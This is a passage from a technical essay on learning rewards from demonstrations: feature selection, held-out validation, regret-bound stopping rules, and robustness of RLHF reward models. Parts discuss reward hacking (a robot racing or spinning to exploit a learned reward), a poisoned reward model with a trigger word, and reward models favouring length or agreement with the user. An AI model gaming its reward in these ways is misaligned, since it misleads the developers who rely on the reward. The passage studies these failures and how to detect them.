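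As the amount of data grew, the best horizon started long, fell sharply, and then gradually rose, whereas the bound suggests that it should only lengthen. Xu and colleagues explain that when demonstrations are very scarce, a long horizon helps the learner extend them to nearby states that the expert never visited, and this benefit outweighs the overfitting. Scarce data is therefore not in itself a reason to choose the simplest option.

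Some features of the experiments probably favour short horizons. Ng and Russell's method normally includes an absolute-value penalty on the reward. Xu and colleagues removed it to isolate the effect of the horizon, but the penalty might have reduced the overfitting at long horizons. For maximum-entropy IRL, they collected new demonstrations for each horizon and kept the total number of steps fixed. With 100 steps, a horizon of 20 gives 5 trajectories and a horizon of 5 gives 20, each from a random starting state. The short horizon therefore had more varied data, an advantage that an engineer with a fixed set of demonstrations would not have. A short horizon may also not be an option for every task. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) points out that lowering the discount factor is not feasible when the task is long and rewards are sparse, as when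 an agent has to reach a distant goal.

The validation pairs also came from the same environment as the training pairs, and often from the same states. Suppose an expert visits 100 states uniformly at random and provides 100 pairs. If the split treats repeated visits as separate pairs, each validation state has a 55% chance of appearing among the 80 training pairs. With 200 pairs, the chance is 80%. The expert always takes the same action in a given state, so the training pairs already contain the correct action for these repeated states.

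Because of this overlap, the check can favour rewards that do little more than copy the expert's actions. With plenty of data, Ng and Russell's method had low error even at very short horizons, because it could match them step by step. Such agreement is weak evidence that the reward would still work if the goal were moved.

### Applying the same check to a feature list

The following procedure applies the check to features. It combines standard components, and Xu and colleagues did not test it in their experiments.

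1. Divide the demonstrations by scene, such as one arrangement of the kitchen, so that every trip through a scene is either in the training set or in the held-out set. If all the trips come from one scene, divide them by whole trajectory.
2. List the candidate feature sets in order of size, for example by starting with the sink and adding one feature at a time.
3. For each set, fit all the weights again on the training scenes. Reusing old weights would give a feature too much weight if it had been standing in for one that has since joined the list.
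4. Plan with the fitted reward in the held-out scenes.
5. Measure how often the robot's choice differs from the owner's. Use the same measure for every feature set, not each set's own feature counts.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until each scene has been held out once, and average the disagreement over scenes.
7. Find the set with the lowest average, and keep the smallest set whose average is within one standard error of it.

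Dividing the demonstrations by scene matters because neighbouring steps of a trip are nearly identical. If one step is in the training set and the next is held out, a reward that has only memorised where the owner walked can still score well on the held-out step. Dividing by scene also exposes correlations that hold in some kitchens but not others, though not those that hold in every kitchen.

Step 7 uses a common statistical rule that favours a simpler model when its results are not clearly worse than those of the best model. The invented results below are for 20 scenes, and the standard error of the lowest average is 3 points.

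| Features | Disagreement in held-out scenes |
|---|---|
| Sink | 34% |
| Sink, stove | 12% |
| Sink, stove, ball | 11% |
| Sink, stove, ball, floor tiles | 10% |
| Sink, stove, ball, floor tiles, window | 13% |

The second-longest list has the lowest disagreement, at 10%, so any list at 13% or below is close enough. The shortest of these contains only the sink and the stove. ALGAE instead stops at the first list that brings the robot's behaviour within a fixed threshold, so it never tries longer lists.

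The rule can also discard a feature the owner cares about if it matters in few scenes. Suppose a fragile ornament stands in one of the 20 scenes, and a robot without an ornament feature makes the wrong choice half the time in that scene. Omitting the feature raises average disagreement by only 2.5 points, which is less than the standard error. An engineer should check the errors in each scene before accepting the shorter list.

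The procedure also takes a lot of computation. With 20 possible features in a fixed order and the scenes divided into five groups, it requires about 100 fits, each followed by planning. If the engineer instead tries every remaining feature at each step and keeps the best, the number of fits rises to about 1,050. Baimukashev and colleagues considered the reverse approach, which starts with all the features and repeatedly removes one, but rejected it as computationally demanding.

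### How much a small validation set can reveal

If a reward mispredicts 10% of the owner's choices, its measured error rate on n independent choices has a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 / n), which is 6.7 percentage points for 20 choices. A reward that mispredicts 20% of choices still has about a one in five chance of making no more than two errors in 20, a measured error rate of 10% or less.

Choices from the same trip are also not independent. Suppose five trips provide 20 choices each, and the correlation between choices on the same trip is 0.2. The 100 choices then carry about as much information as 100 / (1 + 19 × 0.2) ≈ 21 independent choices, and the standard error is again nearly 7 points. Adding trips reduces the standard error much more than recording more choices on each trip.

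Using the same validation set to compare many candidates also tends to make the winner's error rate look too low, because the winner is chosen partly by luck. Suppose 20 feature sets all have a true error rate of 10%, and their errors on 100 held-out choices are independent of each other. On average, the best of them will make only about 5 errors, so its measured error rate will be about half the true rate. The effect is usually smaller in practice because similar feature sets tend to make the same mistakes.

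Hoeffding's inequality limits the error whatever the true rates are. For 20 candidates and n independent choices, all the measured rates lie within t of the true ones with 95% probability if

t = √[ln(2 × 20 / 0.05) / 2n]

For n = 100, t is 18 percentage points, compared with 14 for a single candidate chosen in advance. Most of the margin therefore comes from the small number of choices rather than the number of candidates. Reducing t to 5 points would take about 1,340 choices. The inequality allows for the worst case, so actual errors are usually smaller. But it shows why the engineer needs a separate set of scenes for a final test, used only once, after she has chosen the list.

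In one of the 100-state tasks, 100 demonstrated pairs would leave Xu and colleagues only 20 for validation, so each disagreement would change the measured error by 5 percentage points. They still chose discount factors nearly as well as the oracle, probably because several discount factors led to similar policies, so a wrong choice among them made little difference. Choosing the wrong feature set may do more harm, because two sets can give the same results in every training scene and completely different results in a new one.

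### Penalising longer lists

An engineer with few demonstrations may not want to hold any out for validation. In *Model Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Structural Risk Minimization*, Qu, He and colleagues (2023) choose between feature sets using all the data. They add a penalty for complexity to a measure of misfit. They tested the method on a simulated control problem.

To measure misfit, they estimate how much the expert's total reward would change if the expert's policy changed slightly. Under the true reward an optimal expert cannot gain from a small change, so this gradient should be zero. A reward of zero everywhere would also pass, which Qu and colleagues prevent by requiring weights that are not negative and add up to 1. For a linear reward with M demonstrated trajectories, the penalty is proportional to

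(Φ₁ + Φ₂ + … + Φ_q) / √M

where Φ_p is the largest size of feature p in the data and q is the number of features. Every added feature raises the penalty, so it has to reduce the misfit by more than that to stay on the list.

This takes much less computation than planning with every candidate, but it provides less information about behaviour. A zero gradient shows only that small changes to the expert's policy would not increase the reward. A very different policy, such as Reacher's spinning, might still earn more reward. The penalty also depends on units. If the stove and the ball explain the trips equally well, the method favours whichever feature has the smaller recorded values.

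The guarantee that Qu and colleagues prove weakens as the number of candidate sets, C, grows, through a term proportional to √[ln(4(C + 1)/δ) / 2M]. At 95% confidence, comparing 20 sets instead of one raises this term by only about 21%. As with held-out data, a longer list of candidates does much less harm than a shortage of demonstrations.

A penalty that shrinks as 1/√M may be too strict once there are many demonstrations. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove a faster rate for a form of maximum-entropy IRL with linear rewards. They bound the gap between how well the fitted reward predicts the expert's trajectories and how well the best reward its features allow does so. This bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n trajectories, so four times as many demonstrations cut it to a quarter, rather than to a half as under a 1/√n rate.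 The earlier estimate of k/(2N) for the harm done by k irrelevant features shrinks at the same rate, but it assumed that some setting of the weights reproduces the expert exactly, which the new result doesn't require.

The guarantee for the weights is limited because it measures the error in each direction by how much a change in that direction affects the fit. In the kitchen example, if the ball is always beside the stove, an error of any size in how the weight is split between the ball and the stove counts as zero.

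### Training the reward on the behaviour it produces

Instead of comparing behaviour after fitting, an algorithm can make the comparison part of the fitting. Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *BC-IRL*, adjust the reward so that a policy trained on it takes the same actions as the expert. Their algorithm repeats two steps:

1. Let the current policy act, score the states it visits with the current reward, and improve the policy slightly.
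2. Measure the squared difference between the new policy's actions and the expert's in the demonstrated states. Work out how a small change in the reward would have changed the policy update, and adjust the reward to reduce the difference.

Szot and colleagues developed BC-IRL because they found that maximum-entropy rewards overfit when they are neural networks without hand-designed features. In their simplest task, a point has to move to the centre of a square, and the four demonstrations start from the corners. AIRL, a maximum-entropy method that uses neural networks, learned a reward shaped like an X, high along the demonstrated paths and low elsewhere. BC-IRL learned a reward that rises towards the centre from every direction.

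They then trained new policies on each learned reward, using the original starting positions and new ones that did not overlap with them. The table gives the final squared distance from the goal, with standard errors over three runs. Guided cost learning and f-IRL are two other methods based on maximum entropy.

| Method | Original starting positions | New starting positions |
|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 0.03 ± 0.00 | 0.04 ± 0.01 |
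| Maximum entropy, computed exactly | 0.30 ± 0.40 | 0.36 ± 0.62 |
| AIRL | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.53 ± 0.78 |
| f-IRL | 0.08 ± 0.03 | 1.04 ± 0.15 |
| Guided cost learning | 2.07 ± 0.09 | 1.60 ± 0.08 |

f-IRL shows the clearest evidence of overfitting, because it did well from the original positions and badly from the new ones. Guided cost learning failed from both, and the results for AIRL and exact maximum entropy varied too much between runs for a firm conclusion. The AIRL reward was also less wrong than these results suggest. Because the arms of the X meet at the goal, a new policy given three times as much training reached a squared distance of 0.08. Much of the problem was that the reward gave no guidance away from the demonstrated paths.

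In a harder test, a simulated robot arm had to reach a point in space. The 100 demonstrations had goals inside a cube with 0.2-metre sides, and the test goals came from larger cubes. The table shows the success rates of new policies trained on each reward, and of a policy that copied the expert's actions.

| Side of test cube | Share of test goals in the original cube | BC-IRL | AIRL | Copied actions |
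|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 51% | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| 0.40 m | 12.5% | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| 0.55 m | 5% | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.35 |

In the original cube, BC-IRL succeeded every time and AIRL 96% of the time, so held-out demonstrations with goals from that cube would hardly have distinguished the two rewards. In a separate comparison on the largest cube, more demonstrations did not help AIRL, which succeeded 42% of the time with 5 and 38% with 100. If AIRL had only been fitting chance patterns, 20 times as much data should have helped. More likely, demonstrations from the original cube place few limits on what a neural network predicts far outside it.

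BC-IRL's advantage was less clear when an obstacle blocked the point's path to the centre. From new starting positions its squared distance was 0.79, with a standard error of 0.65, compared with 0.83 for exact maximum entropy. Szot and colleagues describe this as consistent with their other results, but the difference is far too small to show an improvement. The method is also sensitive to its settings. Raising the policy's learning rate from 0.001 to 0.01 cut success in the original cube from 100% to 28% at one setting of the reward's learning rate and to 11% at another.

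Szot and colleagues did not test BC-IRL with irrelevant features, and there is no reason to expect it to identify whether the ball or the stove should be penalised, since penalising either one produces the same route in the training kitchen. An engineer who uses BC-IRL still needs held-out scenes. The algorithm adjusts the reward to match the training demonstrations, so a good match with them is not independent evidence that the reward is right.

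## Deciding when agreement with held-out demonstrations is enough

A robot that learns from demonstrations needs a rule for when to stop asking for more. One option is to hold out some demonstrations and stop once the robot agrees with all the held-out ones. Trinh and colleagues compared this rule with two others. One stops when new demonstrations no longer change the learned policy, and the other stops when a calculation shows that the robot's regret is probably low.

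### Three stopping rules

After each demonstration, the robot refits its reward, finds the best policy for that reward and applies its stopping rule:

- **Unchanged policy:** stop if the last p demonstrations left the policy as it was.
- **Held-out agreement:** set aside every i-th demonstration, and stop if the policy picks the demonstrated action in every held-out state.
- **Regret bound:** stop if normalised regret is at most a threshold ε with, say, 95% probability.

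Normalised regret compares the robot's policy with the best policy and with one that acts at random:

normalised regret = (V* − V_robot) / (V* − V_random)

Each V is the average total reward that a policy earns. A normalised regret of 0 means the robot does as well as possible, 1 means it does no better than acting at random, and anything above 1 means it does worse than random. A threshold on raw regret would work poorly, because multiplying every reward weight by ten multiplies the regret by ten without changing behaviour.

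The robot can't calculate its regret directly, since it doesn't know the true reward. It uses Bayesian IRL, which assigns a probability to every candidate reward R instead of choosing a single one:

P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) P(R)

P(R) is the prior, the probability of R before seeing any demonstrations, and D is the set of demonstrations. P(D | R) is the probability that a person with reward R would give those demonstrations. In this model, she picks action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the total reward for taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards. The constant β describes how reliable she is, from acting at random when β is zero to almost always taking the best action when β is very high.

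The resulting distribution over rewards is called the posterior. A program draws a large sample of rewards from it and calculates the robot's regret under each one. The 95% value-at-risk is the lowest level that regret stays at or below with 95% probability. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) introduced this way of bounding regret, and Trinh and colleagues turned it into a stopping rule.

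### Computing the bound

Suppose that under one sampled reward, the best policy earns 10 points, the robot's policy 9 and a random policy 5. The normalised regret is (10 − 9) / (10 − 5) = 0.2. The program repeats this for 100 sampled rewards and sorts the results. In this invented example, the lowest 92 values are all zero and the rest are

0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.35, 0.40, 0.60

The 95th value, 0.15, is a natural estimate of the 95% value-at-risk. But another sample of 100 might have given a higher figure, so Trinh and colleagues use a value further up the list. Each sampled regret has a 95% chance of falling below the true value-at-risk, so the number that fall below it follows a binomial distribution. The 98th value has an 88% chance of being above the true value-at-risk, and the 99th has a 96% chance. The bound is therefore the 99th value, 0.40. With a threshold of 0.3, the robot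 asks for another demonstration, but it would have stopped if it had used the 95th value.

With 1,000 samples, the bound would be about the 961st value, so more computation reduces the safety margin. (A formula in the main text of the paper gives a position one place too low, the 98th in this example, but the pseudocode in its appendix gives the 99th.)

### How the rules compared

Trinh and colleagues tested the rules on four simulated tasks. In a gridworld and a driving task, which have a limited number of states, each demonstration was one correct action in a randomly chosen state. In a spacecraft-landing task and a lava-avoidance task, which have continuous states, each demonstration was a full trajectory. They scored each rule with the F1 score, which is 1 if the rule stops exactly when regret is below the threshold and falls with every premature or missed stop.

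In the gridworld and driving tasks, the regret bound had an F1 score near 1 and needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than held-out agreement. The two rules' F1 scores did not differ significantly. Stopping when the policy no longer changed was significantly less accurate. It used slightly fewer demonstrations than the regret bound in these two tasks (a median difference of 12%), but more in the continuous tasks. A policy can stay the same because several demonstrations in a row convey the same information.

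Testing for held-out agreement requires many demonstrations, partly because the robot can't learn from the ones it sets aside. Exact agreement is also a very strict test. If two actions are equally good in each of three held-out states, a perfect robot that breaks ties at random matches all three demonstrations only one time in eight, and a larger held-out set makes a full match less likely. The results are therefore evidence mainly against this strict version of the test. A rule that allowed a few disagreements, or any that lost little reward, might have let the robot stop much sooner, but Trinh and colleagues did not try one.

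The researchers also ran a study in which 11 people taught a simulated agent through a web page without knowing which rule was in use. The table gives the average share of states people had to demonstrate and their rating of the final policy from 1 to 5.

| Measure | Regret bound | Unchanged policy | Held-out agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| States demonstrated, gridworld | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| States demonstrated, driving | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
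| Rating, gridworld | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Rating, driving | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

Stopping on the regret bound took significantly fewer demonstrations in both tasks. The differences in ratings were not significant, though a study of 11 people could easily miss a real difference. Part of the reduction in demonstrations reflects a lower standard, because the threshold of 0.3 allowed the robot to stop with up to 30% of a random policy's regret, while held-out agreement allowed no mismatch.

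People needed over 60% fewer demonstrations than the simulated experts at the same threshold. Trinh and colleagues suggest this is because people chose informative states to demonstrate instead of random ones. A robot can get part of this benefit by choosing the states itself. When it asked for a demonstration in the state with the highest value-at-risk, it needed about 13% fewer states than when it chose them at random.

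The participants also made mistakes in 14% of their gridworld demonstrations and 8% of their driving demonstrations. In simulation, the rule's decisions remained more than 95% accurate until about 30% of the demonstrations were suboptimal. However, the bound's accuracy depends on a realistic value of β. Brown and Niekum simulated a demonstrator who acted at random 20% of the time. The bound was highly accurate with β between about 1 and 10, but with β = 50 it was often lower than the true regret, because the method treated the demonstrator's mistakes as evidence about her preferences.

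### When the list contains irrelevant features

A regret bound can also be a fairer way to judge a policy than a comparison of feature counts. Brown and Niekum simulated a motorway with three lanes and dirt on either side. The reward had six features, one for each lane, one for each strip of dirt and one for collisions. A single demonstration of 100 steps avoided collisions and the dirt but changed lanes at random, so the choice between the three lanes was irrelevant. For each of three policies, they calculated two upper bounds on regret, the largest difference between the policy and the demonstration in any feature count and the 95% value-at-risk. Both bounds are in units of reward and are not normalised.

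| Policy | Collisions | Feature-count bound | Value-at-risk bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The feature-count bound ranked the safe driver worst of the three, below one that aimed at other cars. The safe driver spent far more time in the right lane than the demonstrator had, and the bound treats that difference as though it might matter as much as a collision. The value-at-risk bound ranked the three correctly because it gives little weight to rewards that would make the demonstrated actions unlikely. A reward that strongly favours the right lane is one of these, since the demonstrator kept leaving that lane.

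The method could learn this because the demonstrator's choice of lane varied independently of how carefully she avoided collisions, whereas the ball and the stove in the training kitchen varied together.

### When the feature list is wrong

Trinh and colleagues state that their method assumes the robot and the demonstrator share the same features, and they set up their study so that this was true. In the gridworld, participants taught a reward that the researchers had written with the robot's features. In the driving task, participants chose their own weights for a list of features that the researchers supplied, so their rewards could not include anything missing from the list. The rule therefore estimates how many demonstrations are enough for a given list of features, but does not test whether the list is right.

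The kitchen example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the owner has made many training trips by routes A and B, so we know that the two weights sum to −2.2. Suppose also that neither weight is positive and that every division of the sum is equally likely. The robot plans with the average weights, (−1.1, −1.1). Once the ball has moved, it chooses between route C, with one step beside the stove, and route D, with two steps beside the ball. A random choice between two routes loses half the difference between them on average, so normalised regret is 0 for the better route and 2 for the worse one.

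| Features on the list | Scene | Robot's route | 95% value-at-risk | True normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stove and ball | Training | A | 0 | 0 |
| Stove and ball | Ball moved | C | 2 | 2 |
| Ball only | Training | A | 0 | 0 |
| Ball only | Ball moved | C | 0 | 2 |

With both features on the list, every sampled reward favours A in the training kitchen, so the bound is zero and the robot stops asking. In the new kitchen, with the same demonstrations, C is the wrong choice whenever the stove has more than two-thirds of the total weight, as it does in a third of the sampled rewards. That is far more than 5%, so the bound rises to 2 and reveals the problem. Posterior uncertainty about correlated weights therefore helps only if someone calculates regret in a scene where the correlation no longer holds. A simulated scene is enough, and it requires no demonstrations.

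If the robot then asks for demonstrations in the new kitchen and the owner takes route D, the robot switches to D after her first trip. After four such trips in a row, the probability that D is the worse route has dropped to 3.5%. The 95% value-at-risk is therefore zero, and the robot can stop asking for demonstrations with the right behaviour in place.

If the feature list omits the stove, the check gives no warning. The only reward that fits the training trips then penalises the ball, so the robot takes C in the new kitchen with a calculated regret of zero, and more trips in the training kitchen only increase its confidence. For this kind of check, an unnecessary feature is much safer than a missing one. Deleting the stove from the list because the ball explains the trips equally well would make the robot confident when it should be uncertain.

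Adding trips with the ball in different places may not correct the bound if the reward still has no feature for the stove. When the ball is beside the stove on only half the trips, a ball-only reward gives the ball a small positive weight, as in the masking example, and the robot takes B past the stove in the original kitchen. With enough trips and a fixed β, the posterior settles close to this weight, so B is the best route under nearly every sampled reward and the bound is still zero. A comparison with held-out trips would easily reveal the mistake, since the owner takes A nine times out of ten.

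Another safeguard is to estimate β along with the weights. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) did this in an early version of FERL's confidence test. In that test, a low β for every candidate reward suggests a missing feature.

In one experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table while keeping the cup away from their own bodies. The robot had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop, but none for distance from the person. In one arrangement, the method correctly assigned low β to every candidate reward. But from a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop. From one of these paths, the method concluded with high confidence that the person wanted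 to protect the laptop. Its confidence was low for participants who avoided only their bodies and moved the cup straight past the laptop. When all 12 participants' demonstrations were combined, confidence was lower than when people really were avoiding the laptop, but avoiding the laptop was still the leading explanation. As with the ball and the stove, the demonstrations that exposed the problem were those in which the two features differed.

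Even with a complete list, a rule based on regret leaves some weights undetermined by design. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses much the same criterion, that regret should be below ε with high probability, and distinguishes learning a good policy from learning the reward itself. Once the learner knows which action is better in a state, estimating that state's rewards more precisely doesn't improve the policy. In a 10 × 10 grid with two possible starting points, the version that asked for the demonstrations most informative about regret reached zero regret within 50 queries, while the version that tried to learn the reward reduced regret more slowly. Choosing queries to reduce regret is efficient for a robot that will stay in the training environment. A robot that will move to a new kitchen may need information those queries didn't provide,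 such as how to divide the blame between the stove and the ball.

### How an accurate reward can still produce high regret

Developers often report a learned reward's average error on test data instead of its regret. Regret can be very high even when average error is low, as happened with the simulated arm that learned to spin. Suppose the learned reward for the kitchen robot with the stronger motor correctly gives deliveries 1 point but gives racing 2 points instead of 0. If one test trip in 1,000 is a race, the average error is 2 / 1,000 = 0.002. A planner that maximises the learned reward will race on every trip, earning a true reward of 0 each time instead of the 1 point it could have earned by delivering.

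A short calculation shows how much protection the average error does provide. Call the best route b, the robot's chosen route c, the true reward R and the learned reward R̂. Then

regret = [R(b) − R̂(b)] + [R̂(b) − R̂(c)] + [R̂(c) − R(c)]

The middle bracket can't be positive, because the robot chose c for having the highest learned reward. Regret is therefore at most the error on b plus the error on c. If each of these routes makes up at least a share p of the test data, an average absolute error of ε cannot hide errors that add up to more than ε/p, so

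regret ≤ ε / p

Here ε/p is 0.002 / 0.001 = 2, which is no reassurance when only 1 point is at stake. If races had made up a tenth of the test trips, the same mistake would have produced an average error of 0.2, and the developer would have noticed it. Low error guarantees low regret if the error is small compared with p. This requires test data that contain enough of both the best behaviour and whatever the robot will do.

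Demonstrations meet the second half of this condition poorly, because a good demonstrator mostly shows the best behaviour and so gives few examples of bad behaviour.

Mathematical distances between rewards have a similar limitation. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced the EPIC distance and proves that regret approaches zero as the distance does. An intermediate step in the proof bounds regret by the sum of two terms, each at most K/(1 − γ) times the average difference between the rewards, where γ is the discount factor. K must be large if the data used for the comparison rarely include the states that the robot visits; otherwise, the racing robot would contradict the theorem. With γ = 0.95, the bound is 40K times the average difference, so it may allow large regret even when the distance is small.

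*STARC* (2023) criticises EPIC for not bounding regret as a share of the available reward. Losing 1 point is minor if the rewards of different policies span 100 points, but it is the entire range if they span only 1. The paper also proves that two rewards can be far apart by EPIC's measure and still lead to low regret, which would cause false alarms. The STARC distance runs from 0, when two rewards rank policies nearly the same way, to about 1, when they rank them in nearly opposite ways. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), it gives both upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, so a large distance implies that some policy choice would have high regret. But like EPIC, STARC requires the true reward, so it is of little use outside simulation.

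### Limiting how far the robot optimises

If the danger comes from behaviour that is rare in the test data, a penalty can keep the robot close to the behaviour in those data. *Correlated Proxies* proves a guarantee for this kind of penalty. It assumes that the learned reward has a correlation of r with the true reward in the states visited by a reference policy, such as one that imitates the demonstrator.

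The reasoning takes only a few steps:

1. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy. The learned reward then equals r × (true reward) + √(1 − r²) × e, where e is an error with mean 0 and variance 1 that is uncorrelated with the true reward.
2. Let w(s) be how many times as often the new policy visits state s as the reference policy does. The average of (w − 1)² under the reference policy is called the chi-squared divergence, χ². It is zero if the two policies visit all states equally often.
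3. The new policy can increase e only by changing how often it visits each state. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of e can rise by at most √χ².
4. Subtracting this largest possible gain from error, and assuming that r is positive, gives

true gain ≥ [learned gain − √(1 − r²) × √χ²] / r

Suppose the correlation r is 0.9, so √(1 − r²) is about 0.44. If the new policy gains 1 standard deviation of learned reward with χ² = 1, the true reward rises by at least 0.63. If it gains 3 standard deviations by moving much further from the starting policy, with χ² = 100, the guaranteed minimum change is −1.5, so the robot may do worse than it did under the starting policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) defines reward hacking as optimising the learned reward in a way that leaves true reward below the reference policy's. It gives the penalty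 strength as λ = σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the learned reward, so a weaker correlation requires a stronger penalty.

*Correlated Proxies* recommends penalising differences in the states visited. The more common practice is to penalise differences in action probabilities, but a slight change in steering at every step barely alters those probabilities and can still take a robot to the other side of the room.

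The guarantee does not identify which feature the owner cares about. It also requires an estimate of r, which someone could get by having her score a sample of trips. A reference policy copied from trips in the training kitchen may not show what the owner would do once the ball has moved. A reward that penalises only the ball can also have a perfect correlation if it is measured while the ball is beside the stove.

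The penalty makes held-out demonstrations from familiar scenes more informative, because the robot spends most of its time in states like those in the test data. Without such a penalty, it is essential to plan with the learned reward in the held-out scenes, as in the cross-validation procedure. This tests the route the robot chooses, whereas scoring the learned reward on the owner's recorded trips mostly tests it on routes that were already good.

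## Reward models for language models

For most of the rewards discussed so far, an engineer chose the input features and could delete an irrelevant one after noticing it. Chatbot developers don't have a list of features to edit. They use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a large neural network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score responses. The developers then train the chatbot to write responses that score highly. In reinforcement learning terms, the chatbot is the policy and each response is a trajectory.

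A typical reward model computes

r(x, y) = w·h(x, y)

A reward model scores a response y to a prompt x as w · h(x, y), where h(x, y) is a list of a few thousand numbers that a pretrained language model computes from the text, and w is a list of weights. Developers fit this score with the Bradley–Terry model. Like the earlier reward, it is a weighted sum of features, but training adjusts h as well as w. Many of the numbers in h may carry a little information about the response's length, so deleting one of them does not remove length from the reward.

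If people prefer thorough answers and thorough answers tend to be long, the comparisons do not show whether people wanted thoroughness or length, just as trips through the training kitchen did not show whether the stove or the ball mattered. Formatting and agreement with the user can gain weight in the learned reward in the same way. The error can also be an unexpected bias against length. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary reward models for maths problems tended to give longer solutions lower scores.

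### Deciding which features are spurious

Nobody has the true reward for open-ended text, so researchers need another way to tell which features are irrelevant. One way is to ask a language model what matters and treat everything else as spurious. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called CROME. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash lists the attributes that should determine an answer's quality, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites answers to make one attribute better or worse. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.

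CROME also trains on pairs of answers that should receive equal scores. It makes each pair by attaching two existing answers to an unrelated question, so nobody has to list the spurious features in advance. Neither answer addresses the new question, so differences in length or tone should not affect the score.

A reward can satisfy all these ties and still favour long answers. Suppose it equals relevance × (accuracy + length). Both answers have zero relevance to an unrelated question, so they both score zero and tie, but length still raises the score of an answer to an ordinary question. The rewritten pairs may not correct this, because a more complete answer is usually longer too. Srivastava and colleagues also tried a more direct kind of tie. They had a language model rewrite the worse answer to match the content of the better one while keeping its original style.

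The direct ties gave the best results on reWordBench, which tests whether a reward model still ranks responses correctly after changes that preserve their meaning. The unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons. A developer choosing between the two by RewardBench would have picked the version less robust to rewording.

Srivastava and colleagues also prove that, with ideal edits, the error depends only logarithmically on the number of spurious attributes. The proof uses an absolute-value constraint on the weights, and the result resembles Ng's. But the proof assumes that editing a relevant attribute leaves the spurious ones unchanged, and real edits often change them too.

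Another approach is to change the responses in a way that should not matter and see whether the ranking reverses. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes three such changes: paraphrasing both responses, adding stock phrases to them, and inserting a trigger word that reverses the rankings of a deliberately poisoned reward model. The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder to look for the cause. This is a network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a much longer list in which few entries are active at once. They call an entry unstable if changing the text shifts the difference between the two responses' values for that entry by more than a set amount.

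The longer list made altered text much easier to detect. For one reward model based on Llama, a classifier using the list distinguished paraphrased pairs in a safety dataset from the originals with 94.6% accuracy, compared with 50.9% using the raw numbers. Correcting the ranking was harder. A learned correction restored the right ranking for 81.3% of the pairs with added phrases but only 20.5% of the paraphrased pairs. Suppressing the entries that the changes had most strongly activated restored it for 25.2% and 29.5%, respectively. In a model based on Qwen, suppression also reduced accuracy on a broader benchmark from 83.0% to below 60%, so the suppressed entries probably carried useful information.

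Some of these changes may also fail to preserve what people care about. In one test, the better response ended with a warning that it might be harmful or misleading, and the worse one with a claim that it was helpful and safe. A reader could reasonably mark down a good answer for ending with a false warning.

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) presents REFORM, a method that searches for a reward model's errors instead of applying a fixed set of changes. REFORM starts with a language model that writes good responses. At each step, it considers the most likely next words and picks one that the reward model scores low, while trying to keep the text fluent. The result should be a good response with a low score. A second language model, trained on reversed preferences, produces bad responses with high scores. If a variant reverses the reward model's ranking,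 REFORM adds it to the training data with the correct label. It then retrains the reward model.

The extra examples enlarged the training set by about 10%. On average, the retrained models lost less accuracy when test responses contained padding, repetition, misspellings or unusual capitals, although the method did not help with capitals. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another, but each test had only 512 pairs, so these drops could be due to chance. Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that REFORM finds failures without explaining them. They also used the generated examples without human checks, so a bad response labelled "good" would have taught the reward model a new error.

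Yang and colleagues use predictiveness as their criterion. Their method, CausalRM, splits h into two parts and lets the score depend only on the first. A small adversary network learns to predict people's preferences from the second part, and training adjusts the split to make this difficult. A penalty limits how much information the first part holds, and another term requires the two parts together to reconstruct h.

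This criterion has a weakness, because length causes trouble when it predicts preferences. If longer responses won most comparisons, the adversary could use length, so training would remove length from the second part and leave it available to the score. Only the information penalty would tend to reduce the score's dependence on length.

Yang and colleagues tested this kind of correlation. They added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. So when only one response in a pair had the phrase, that response was the preferred one about 94% of the time. In the test data, they added the phrase to 30% of responses regardless of quality. The table gives accuracy on test pairs from the same source as the training pairs.

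| Reward model | Clean data | Phrase added |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.6% | 59.2% |
| InfoRM (information penalty only) | 70.8% | 66.8% |
| CausalRM | 72.3% | 70.6% |

If the standard model had relied entirely on the phrase whenever only one response contained it, its accuracy would have fallen to about 62%, so its actual accuracy of 59.2% is consistent with heavy reliance. InfoRM, an earlier method with the information penalty but no split, avoided most of the drop in accuracy, so the penalty may account for much of CausalRM's robustness.

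### Benchmark accuracy and the trained model's behaviour

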